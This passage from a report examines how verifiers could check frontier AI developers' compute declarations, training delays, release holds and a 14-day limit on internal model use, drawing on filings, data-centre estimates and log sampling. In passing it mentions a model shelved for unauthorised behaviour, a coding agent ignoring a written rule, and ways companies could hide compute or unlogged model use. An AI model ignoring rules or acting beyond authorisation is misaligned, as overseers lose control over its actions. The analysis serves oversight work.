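Employees can report that a cluster is missing from a declaration only if they know what the company declared. If the declaration is confidential, an engineer who uses a cluster in another country may assume that the verifier already knows about it. Interviewers can avoid this problem by asking staff which clusters they send jobs to and checking the answers against the declaration. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a company could stop employees from contacting a verifier on their own. Reports may be mistaken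 or malicious, so a verifier would still want to confirm them with logs or an inspection.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

Epoch AI's *Data centers*, in a version from late November 2026, covers 96 AI sites with a combined IT power capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads. For most sites Epoch has no chip count, so it works from the outside of the building:

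1. Find the site through news reports, permits or satellite images.
2. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove.
3. Adjust for heat from other equipment to get the IT power.
4. Infer the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, and divide the IT power by the power each chip needs.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water capacity listed in a permit for the towers corresponds to about 212 MW.

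Even if the cooling estimate is right, converting power into a number of chips can introduce errors. By Epoch's figures, an H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment needs 1,453 watts, so a building with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 69,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. Filled with GB200s, the same building would hold the equivalent of about 121,000 H100s, over 75% more.

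Epoch says its model's estimate of a cooling system's capacity could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how the owner operates the system. Where another figure was available for comparison, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch had partly tuned the model on those cases, so it may do worse at new sites. Further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

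Some mistakes have been much larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. It caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A similar mistake with a plausible result would be harder to spot. Having several sources helps. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

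Epoch estimated on 6 November that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. The database consists mostly of American sites that opened in 2024 or later, and Epoch acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant compute. A single 90 MW site could hold about 62,000 H100s, enough for three simultaneous training runs of 20,000 chips each.

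### Who is using the building, and for what

Even a perfect measurement of a building's power would not identify who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Omaha site has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google as the owner, but Google DeepMind only as a "speculative" user. If the true capacity were 1.4 times the estimate, the site would have room for another 80,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as the example run needs, and the satellite image would not show who was using them.

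Ownership of a data centre also doesn't reliably show who is using it. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, so a run in one of its buildings could belong to SpaceX's own AI developers or to a competitor.

Power capacity also doesn't show what the tenant is doing. It limits how much power the chips can draw, whether they are pretraining a model, answering customers or sitting idle. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, so a verifier who knew that OpenAI had rented a whole building still wouldn't know what it was used for. The verifier can identify the tenant from the cloud provider's contracts, but would usually need the tenant's job logs to tell which model it was training.

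### How large a run the error could hide

To see what these uncertainties mean for a hidden run, suppose a government asks every owner of one chip model to declare how many it has. The best outside estimate of sales is 1 million chips, with a 90% interval of 700,000 to 1.4 million, about as wide as most of Epoch's intervals. Owners declare 950,000, and the government estimates that another 50,000 have broken down or are awaiting installation.

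| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Broken or awaiting installation | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Declared by all owners | 950,000 | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Unexplained | −300,000 | 0 | 400,000 |

The middle column balances exactly. The low estimate can't be right if the declarations are honest, since owners can't have more chips than the manufacturer sold. But the high estimate leaves 400,000 chips unexplained. At the speed used earlier, they could perform 8.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, enough for 20 of the example runs. Doubling the allowance for broken and uninstalled chips would still leave enough for 17.5 runs.

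Those 400,000 chips would probably not all be hidden at one site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. A single site at the top of that range could perform 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, five times as many as the example run. If developers can train efficiently across several sites, the limit on the size of a hidden site becomes less useful, and the verifier again has to allow for a run that uses all 400,000 chips.

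To rule out 20,000 missing chips, the government would have to know the supply to within 2%. No estimate from revenue and average prices is nearly that precise. The manufacturer's shipping records might be, if the government could also check what had happened to the chips after they shipped.

Estimates for a single developer are no more precise. Epoch's median estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.717 million. If Anthropic had declared 1.19 million, it could have another 527,000 undeclared and still be within the interval. That is equivalent to 26 clusters the size of the example.

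The evidence behind this estimate also conflicts. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests explanations for the gap, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year. It can link Anthropic to two large Amazon sites, which together have 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so about half of the estimated total isn't tied to a particular building.

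Epoch's estimate for OpenAI relies mainly on the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, so it would probably miss any cluster that OpenAI left out of that figure. A second method, based on reported cloud spending, gives a median of 1.64 million, close to the first method's 1.74 million, but its interval is even wider. The agreement is reassuring about the general scale of OpenAI's compute, but it can't rule out a missing cluster of 20,000 chips, which would be little more than 1% of the total.

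### Why smaller gaps matter more over time

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect any limit based on dangerous capabilities to fall over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a particular capability halves every year. A model that takes 20,000 chips 60 days to train today would take 10,000 chips the same time next year, and a site of that size is about the smallest that satellites reliably find. In just over four years it would need 1,000 chips, whose cooling equipment would not stand out.

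People disagree about how much compute is enough to matter. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a ceiling for a training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed used earlier, reaching the highest ceiling in 60 days would take about 480,000 chips, slightly more than the 400,000 left unexplained above. Reaching the lowest would take about 480 chips, and outside observers are unlikely to find a site that small.

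A promise about a company's next flagship model is different, because developers use progress in algorithms to build better models as well as cheaper ones, and their fleets keep growing. A hidden cluster of 20,000 H100s would have equalled 19% of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2023, but only about 1% two years later. A cluster of that size would be less and less likely to be enough for a competitive flagship. But the errors in outside estimates grow in proportion to the fleet. An estimate 25% too low would have missed about 26,000 H100-equivalents in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023, and about 440,000 at the end of 2025.

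## Budgets, contracts and investor filings

A hidden cluster costs money, so a verifier can also look for one in financial records. These records may help date a plan too, because companies approve budgets and sign contracts months or years before a training run starts. But most public financial figures come from documents that companies wrote for investors, who care more about profit than about when a run begins.

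### What the paperwork can show

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approved budget | How much managers set aside for a project, and for which months | Whether staff spent it that way |
| Cloud contract | Capacity, dates and minimum payments | Which jobs will run |
| Chip order | Number, type and delivery dates | Where the chips go and when they start work |
| Power agreement | Site, megawatts and connection date | Who uses the building, and for what |
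| Invoice | What a supplier charged for in a given month | Whether the chips were busy |

The most useful document for checking a delayed run is the budget from before the announcement. If managers had set aside money for pretraining in November and December, the revised budget should show that spending in January or later and other work for the chips in the meantime. Budgets are confidential, so only an evaluator inside the company could make this comparison.

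Suppliers keep their own copies of contracts and invoices, so an auditor can ask them to confirm the amounts. This makes it risky for a developer to alter its copies. A supplier may not be fully independent, however. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute.

Power agreements may not name the developer. When a developer leases capacity in an existing data centre, the utility's customer may be the landlord. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that the company was still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.

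### From dollars to chip-hours

A run on 100,000 chips for 60 days uses 100,000 × 24 × 60 = 144 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $288 million.

The same run can appear in the accounts at very different amounts. The figures below are illustrative, and the last two rows leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
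| Rented at the standard price | $2 per chip-hour | $288 million |
| Rented at a discount | 30% off | $202 million |
| Rented, with idle time | 20% of the paid hours go unused | $360 million |
| Owned, written off over five years | $30,000 per chip | $99 million |
| Owned, written off over three years | $30,000 per chip | $164 million |

The last two rows differ only in how long a chip is assumed to stay useful, which is an accounting choice. Leases add another choice. Under US accounting rules, a company generally spreads the cost of an operating lease evenly over the lease term. It treats a finance lease more like a purchase on credit, with separate charges for interest and the equipment's declining value.

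A verifier usually has to estimate compute from a bill. If a developer pays $288 million at $1.40 per chip-hour, it gets 206 million chip-hours. A verifier who assumes a price of $2 would count only 144 million, and the missing 62 million would be enough for two of the earlier 28.8-million-hour runs. The verifier therefore needs the contract price, including any credits or rebates, and the type of chip. Anthropic uses four families of chips and doesn't publish each family's share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

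Even a rough conversion of spending into chips can reveal a large change. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of short-term compute purchases turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss. At $2 per chip-hour, that sum buys 2.5 billion chip-hours, or about 1.1 million chips running for the whole quarter. At $4, which may be more realistic for capacity bought at short notice, it buys half as many.

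Short-term compute purchases deserve more attention than long contracts when evaluators check a developer's plans. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought some of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Those orders can't reflect a decision that managers made last month, but a sudden rental might. An evaluator who saw $5 billion of extra compute in one quarter should ask what it was for, although the reason could simply be that more people were using Claude.

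### Why spending may not fall during a pause

Many compute contracts prevent a developer that pauses training from spending less. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic will pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion, all "regardless of actual usage". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time.

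Suppose a company with such contracts postpones a 20,000-chip training run by six weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost it $40 million over that time whether they train the model, do something else or sit idle, so the invoice would look the same in each case. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its available compute, so it could probably earn money from chips freed by such a delay.

The published totals are even less useful for working out a start date. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) carries a September Reuters report, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus, that put planned obligations at $518 billion. IBTimes UK reported that about 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. In October, the *New York Times* counted agreements worth up to $807 billion. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*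 (2026) notes that some were conditional and that the final cost could depend on how much capacity suppliers delivered.

Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its public filing of 26 October and filled it in a week later, with a total of $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that the total excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under agreements with no fixed sum.

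The $518 billion and $895.4 billion totals come from different documents and count different things, so the increase does not represent five weeks of new orders. A verifier would have to compare the contracts one by one to find out what had changed. Even then, much of the money is for capacity in the 2030s and 2040s and has no bearing on whether a run begins this January.

Commitments can also change if money runs short. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its compute spending. If growth slowed, the company might renegotiate its contracts, or postpone a training run to save money and describe the delay as caution. A verifier who saw a contract amendment from the same month would at least know to ask whether the delay was financial.

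### The same chips can train or serve

The main weakness of financial evidence is that a developer can switch a rented cluster between training models and serving customers without the rent changing. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough division of its spending on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware started from the company's total of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude cost an estimated $640 million at most. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

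That remainder is far too broad for checking a training plan. At $2 per chip-hour, the 28.8-million-hour run would cost $57.6 million, or about 1% of the remainder, and the 100,000-chip run would cost about 5%. Anthropic could have started either run early without making the half-year figure look unusual. The figure also would not separate pretraining from reinforcement learning or from staff using Claude to write code.

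Outsiders know even less about safety spending. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. In a separate post, the company said that safety received 6% of its compute for AI research and development during a sample week in July. That week could be typical or unusually high, and a single week would be a poor test of a promise like OpenAI's 20% pledge, which runs over four years. Job logs would settle most of these questions about what compute is used for.

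### The delay in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told investors five weeks before Amodei's essay that it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new base model by over a month. Tech Trenches quotes the passage, which is in the risk factors of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public.

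| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks |
| Dates | None reported | From November to January |
| Reason | Protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Security of the weights and quality of alignment |
| Context | A risk to revenue and competitiveness | A voluntary step towards a slower pace |

These accounts are compatible, and Tech Trenches treats them as describing the same delay. That is probably right, but the wording doesn't prove it. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* described a pause of more than a month, which could mean a pause that had already ended. A run due in November could not have been a month late on 26 October. If the prospectus described an earlier delay, there were two delays. An evaluator could check whether the model had the same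 internal name in both cases.

The stated reasons also differ. Anthropic may have added alignment as a reason after October, or left it out of a passage about theft.

If both documents refer to the same delay, the filing shows that Anthropic had decided on it before November began, so the company did not invent the delay to excuse a start date that had already passed. Anthropic could still have known in October that its chips or code would be late.

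Earlier drafts might narrow down when Anthropic decided on the delay. Anthropic first submitted the document confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before the public version. National Law Review compared versions to track changes in the contract table, and a verifier could do the same with the risk factors. Anthropic would have made the decision no later than the date of the first draft that mentions the delay.

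### What legal liability adds

Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks selling its shares for damages if the registration statement was materially false when it took effect, or was misleading because it left out a material fact. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to ask for evidence before the company files. This liability makes the October disclosure more credible than a blog post.

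The SEC does not verify the accuracy of a prospectus for investors. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The company's lawyers and bankers may have seen a training schedule, but nobody has published one.

Liability is also poorly suited to enforcing this promise. Section 11 compensates investors only for losses below the offering price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) gives that price as $83, and the shares opened 34% higher. Investors have no such losses to recover while the shares stay above $83. Shareholders would also have little reason to complain if Anthropic had secretly trained its model on time, since a delay was supposed to hurt the business. Those who wanted the pause for safety would have the most reason to object,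 but they may not own shares. The SEC can act even if no investor has lost money, but it would first need to suspect that the statement was false.

A false statement also has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A six-week delay might not qualify. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, according to Tech Trenches, although index funds had to buy the shares that day.

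The January date has weaker legal backing than the October disclosure. Amodei published it after the share sale, so investors would have to rely on general fraud rules and show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. US law also gives listed companies extra protection for forward-looking statements that carry suitable warnings, but this does not cover statements in an initial public offering. If Anthropic starts in March instead, it will have changed a plan it openly said might change.

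### OpenAI's moving projections

Companies can revise spending plans by large amounts without breaking any promise. In September 2025, Reuters cited a report in The Information that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously projected. In November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend roughly $600 billion on compute by 2030.

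None of these figures proves that another was false. Cash burn is what a company spends beyond what it takes in, so it doesn't measure compute. The $1.4 trillion covers a longer period than the $600 billion, and much of it could fall after 2030. It averages $175 billion a year over eight years, while the $600 billion averages $120 billion a year if it covers 2026 to 2030. If those averages were comparable, the $55 billion annual gap would pay for 3.1 million chips running all year at $2 per chip-hour.

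A projection becomes more useful if the company publishes the same measure for the same years each time and explains what has changed. A verifier could then tell whether a lower projection reflects cheaper chips or a cancelled data centre. States that exchange military budgets need common definitions for the same reason.

### How accountants examine a forecast

Accountants use the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3400 (ISAE 3400) to report on financial information about the future, which nobody can yet confirm. For example, a company might use it for a profit forecast that it shows to a lender.

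Under the standard, a forecast rests on what managers expect to happen and what they expect to do. A projection also uses hypothetical assumptions, such as the opening of a factory the company has not yet decided to build. The accountant looks for evidence on whether the managers' best estimates are unreasonable and whether any hypothetical assumptions suit the purpose of the document. The accountant also checks the arithmetic, checks that the company has disclosed its important assumptions, and compares the accounting methods with those in its past accounts. They may also look at how accurate the managers' earlier forecasts were.

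The accountant reports only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. They give a firmer opinion on whether the company prepared the figures properly from those assumptions. They also warn that actual results are likely to differ from the forecast, and they do not say whether the company will achieve it. If an important assumption is unreasonable, they must give an adverse opinion or withdraw from the engagement.

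An AI evaluator could use this approach to check the earlier plan to train on 20,000 chips from early March, with a ceiling of 30.24 million chip-hours. The plan assumes that crashes and repeated jobs will add no more than 5%. If they added 9%, 11% and 13% to the developer's last three runs, that assumption is unreasonable. At 11%, the new run would need about 32 million chip-hours and exceed the ceiling.

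The evaluator would then compare the plan with the budget. At $2 per chip-hour, using the full ceiling would cost $60.5 million. If managers have approved only $45 million, the money will run out after about 47 days of a 60-day run. The explanation may be harmless, such as a second payment due in April, but the evaluator should see evidence of it before signing anything.

If everything checked out, the report might read:

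> We examined the plan dated 10 February. Nothing we saw by 20 February suggests that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the plan. The compute total follows from those assumptions and agrees with the approved budget and the chip reservations. The run may start later or use more compute than planned. We give no opinion on whether the developer will keep to the plan or has other runs under way.

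A plan checked this way would be much stronger evidence than a press release, because someone outside the company would have compared it with the money and the chips. But developers have more control over a start date than most companies have over their sales. A warning that results may differ can reasonably excuse a delay caused by late chips, but it should not excuse an early start, because someone has to decide to start early. The evaluator would need to return in March to check the logs.

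Anthropic's January start depends on the company being satisfied with its security and alignment work, so an evaluator who found that the schedule makes sense would also have to say that this assumes the work finishes on time. To judge whether it will, the evaluator would need to know what the company still has to do and what result would count as good enough.

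## Checking plans for release and internal use

Once a model exists, a developer's promises are mostly about who may use it and for what, and each promise needs different evidence. The developer may say that it will withhold the model until some condition is met, give it only to certain users, or not use it for certain internal work. It may also say that customers get the same model that outsiders assessed.

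| Promise | Evidence | What could mislead a checker |
|---|---|---|
| No release before a condition is met | The dated release approval, the test result behind it, and the first customer request | A "preview" that the company does not count as a release |
| Only certain users get the model | The list of approved accounts, compared with the accounts that sent requests | Shared or stolen passwords |
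| No internal use for a stated purpose | Internal service logs, job records and samples of the work | Misleading labels, or private copies of the model |
| The served model is the assessed model | Fingerprints of the model version, and the same test questions put to both | Different filters around the same weights |

A service log records each request to a model, with the account, the time and the model version. Some companies also keep the text of the request and the answer.

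### Holding a model back

A public release is the easiest event in a plan to observe. If a developer promises not to release a model before 1 March and it appears in the developer's app on 20 February, customers will notice within hours. The original launch date of a model that was held back is much harder to confirm, and so are the reasons for holding it back, as they were with Claude 3.5 Opus.

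Anthropic's current release pause shows the difficulty. Amodei wrote in his November essay that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (reported in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous uses, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause would last until Anthropic improved them.

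Yet Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions the continuing updates. The hold may have begun after 9 November, or Anthropic may not count updates as new frontier models. The word "recently" is consistent with either explanation. An evaluator could settle the question by checking the launch calendar from before the hold and the record of the decision.

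The evaluator would also need to know what standard the classifiers have to meet. For example, Anthropic might require them to block 98% of a fixed set of 5,000 dangerous requests, or 4,900. If they blocked 4,825 in November, they would be 75 short. Unless the company writes down such a number before the hold begins, it can end the hold whenever it decides the classifiers are good enough.

Press coverage made the hold harder to follow by confusing it with the pretraining delay. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, and that the delay gave researchers six more weeks to strengthen that model's safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to a release in its headline, although the article explains that Anthropic had postponed training. Anthropic can't release a model it hasn't begun to train, so a reader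 who waited for that release wouldn't find out whether the company was keeping to the hold.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is simpler because it concerned one named model. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, adds that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October.

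| Question | What the public can check | What an evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model of that name go on sale in October? | OpenAI's apps and price list | Nothing more |
| Had OpenAI planned an October launch? | Press reports | The launch calendar from before the decision |
| Was safety the reason? | OpenAI's statement | September's test results and the approval record |
| Did staff go on using the model? | Nothing | Internal access lists and service logs |
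| Is a later release the same model under a new name? | Hints from its behaviour | Fingerprints and the history of its checkpoints |

The last question applies to anything OpenAI released after September. OpenAI could train the shelved model further until it behaved properly and sell the result under a new name, which would be a good outcome. It could also put a stricter filter around nearly the same weights. Customers would see a new name in both cases, but an evaluator could trace the new model's checkpoints back to September and repeat the tests that had worried the researchers.

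### Limited release

A developer that gives a model to a few customers has to say whether this counts as a release. This was disputed in the case of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave to a small set of outside customers through a research programme. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that this access might have counted as a public deployment under the company's safety policy at the time. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its earlier risk analysis, immediately for a public deployment and within 30 days for some internal deployments. A plan could avoid this dispute by defining release as the first request from anyone outside the company.

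An accurate access list does not rule out access by people who are not on it. Tech Trenches recalls that in April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos model on the day the company announced that it was too dangerous for the public. The list of approved users may have been accurate that day, so an evaluator has to compare the list with the service log as well. Even then, if an approved customer shares its password with another company, the log will show only the approved account. A sudden rise in that account's requests, or requests from an unexpected country, would be a reason to ask whether the account is being shared.

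### Is this the model that outsiders assessed?

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the weights file, which should be the same for the assessed model and the served one. But developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model's behaviour changes only slightly. The evaluator would then have to watch the compression or repeat it.

Identical weights can also give different answers if the developer changes the standing instructions that accompany every request, adds a filter, or uses a router that sends some requests to a cheaper model. A useful fingerprint therefore covers all of these, and the developer should log a new version whenever one changes.

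Anthropic caused an uproar in June 2026 with a restriction of this kind on Claude Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Anthropic planned to give subtly worse answers to requests that appeared to be "targeting frontier LLM development", and that it said users would not see the difference. Critics worried that researchers could no longer measure the model properly. Anthropic soon withdrew the policy, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

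The public could debate the restriction because Anthropic had announced it. Testing through the public interface might not have revealed it. If one in 1,000 test questions concerned building language models, a set of 1,000 random questions would have a 37% chance of including none. A tester who did include some would still have to recognise a deliberately weakened answer without knowing what the full model would have written.

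Public tests are better at catching a complete substitution than a partial one. If the substitute model answers 5% of the test questions in a recognisably different way, a tester who asks 60 questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one such answer. If the developer uses the substitute for only one request in ten, the tester needs about 600 questions for the same chance. The same model can also answer a question differently each time, so the tester must first learn how much the assessed model's answers vary.

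An evaluator inside the company can send the same questions to the assessed weights and to the public service, then compare the answers. They could do this years later, because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those in significant internal use, for as long as the company exists. They would also need the filters and standing instructions that were in use on the day being checked.

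### What government testers learn

Government institutes get access to some models before customers do. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the outside organisations that have tested its models. An evaluator could use the dates when these institutes received checkpoints to help check when training began.

A pre-release test also suggests that the company is thinking about a launch, but doesn't commit it to one. The developer may shelve the model when it sees the results, train it for another month, or release it to a few customers while the testers are still working. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an overview compiled largely with Claude's help, miclchen warns that the checkpoint testers receive may differ meaningfully from the model customers get. Many companies also don't disclose how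 long testers had, and testers who got access seven days before a launch may not have spent all seven days testing.

Testers could make their results more useful by recording the model's fingerprint, or hash, and repeating some of their questions on the day of release. If they work through an online connection, they have to trust the company's hash, because they never hold the model file. An evaluator on site could compute the hash for them.

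None of this shows how the company itself uses the model, because testers see only the answers to their own questions. While they test a model's knowledge of biology, 5,000 copies of it could be writing training code for its successor without changing the test results. thezvi worries instead that nothing forces a company to act on the results, even though labs already run these tests and admit outside testers. Even if a government had the power to block internal use, it would need service logs to know whether a company had obeyed.

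This is also the main objection to judging a slowdown by releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that when labs keep building but release their models later, capabilities grow as fast as before. Release delays may still matter for other reasons. According to ChinaTalk, they would deprive Chinese developers of models to learn from. But checking whether a developer has slowed its research requires looking at what staff do with unreleased models, which customers can't see.

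### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic's new rule limits that kind of use. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to further the development of later models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Tech Trenches adds that alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that in turn build better ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait, and that he considers even a short one enough to keep a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

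Tech Trenches compares the rule to the instructions its author gives coding agents, one of which twice ignored a rule written in capitals. It points out that Amodei's essay does not say anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model or publish the log.

To check whether a developer kept to a 14-day wait between the end of training and free internal use, the evaluator first has to decide when training ended. If a model finishes pretraining on 10 March and reinforcement learning on 30 April, then gets small safety corrections until 8 May, the wait could end on 24 March, 14 May or 22 May. Counting from the end of pretraining would let staff use the model freely from late March, even though reinforcement learning was still making it more capable. With either later date, staff could use its checkpoints throughout April because the 14 days would not have begun.

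Both gaps close if the ban starts with the first checkpoint that outperforms the company's best existing model and ends 14 days after the last change to the weights. The evaluator can find the time of that change from the scheduler log and the final checkpoint's timestamp. The company should also decide how to treat later updates. Staff can keep using the older version if each small update restarts the 14 days only for the updated version. If small updates never count, a series of them could produce a much better model without any wait.

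**Tracing access.** The evaluator lists every copy of the model, including compressed ones and versions that staff have trained further. Most requests probably pass through an internal service, whose log should show which people and programs used each copy. An engineer with access to the weights could also run a private copy outside this service, as an ordinary computing job, so the evaluator must search the scheduler log for any job that loaded one of the listed copies.

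The evaluator can also compare the chip-hours available with the chip-hours logged. If the company sets aside 800 chips to run the model for 14 days, they supply 268,800 chip-hours. If logged requests account for 190,000, the evaluator should ask what happened to the other 78,800. Many of the chips may have been idle, but an unlogged group of users would leave the same kind of gap.

**Sampling the work.** Suppose staff and their agents start 40,000 sessions with the model in those two weeks. If 1% of the sessions break the rule, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 sessions break it, the chance falls to 14%. The evaluator can improve those odds by taking more of the sample from teams that build models. If those teams account for 2,000 of the sessions, including all 20 forbidden ones, a random sample of 300 from their sessions again has at least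 a 95% chance of including one. Reading 300 sessions at ten minutes each takes 50 hours.

The evaluator should give extra attention to long sessions, because a single agent working for three days can do more forbidden research than someone could do by asking hundreds of short questions about a line of code.

It is better to judge borderline cases by what the result will be used for than by the user's label, because "safety" is the label that makes a job legal.

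| Job for the new model | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing faster code for the next pretraining run | Forbidden | It directly helps to build a more capable model |
| Looking for weaknesses in the company's network | Allowed | This is security work |
| Answering questions that test it for dangerous knowledge | Allowed | Staff are studying the model, not using it as a researcher |
| Writing training tasks that reward honesty in long coding projects | Wait | The tasks could also make later models better at coding |
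| Repairing the program that assigns jobs to chips | Wait | Safety teams and pretraining teams both use it |

Because the wait is at most two weeks, the team can postpone a job when two reviewers disagree about it. An urgent security repair shouldn't wait, but the team can record why it was urgent and let the evaluator review the decision afterwards.

The evaluator also has to track how the company uses the model's output. In the first week, a safety team might legitimately have the model write a million examples of risky behaviour to train a monitor. If the pretraining team adds those examples to the next model's data on day 20, the new model will have helped to build its successor with work it did during the 14 days. The evaluator can find such cases later if the company's workload ledger records where the output was stored.

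### Sixty to ninety days by law

For legislation, Amodei proposes a much longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and bar developers from using them to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt here too. It adds that Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so the company could drop the 14-day rule without breaking its word.

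Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. He used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much each wait would delay two milestones.

| Wait | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

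By the same method, the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges. He also generously assumed that the statutory wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. A law limited to "significantly" better models might achieve less, unless the agency compared each version with the last one that had completed its wait.

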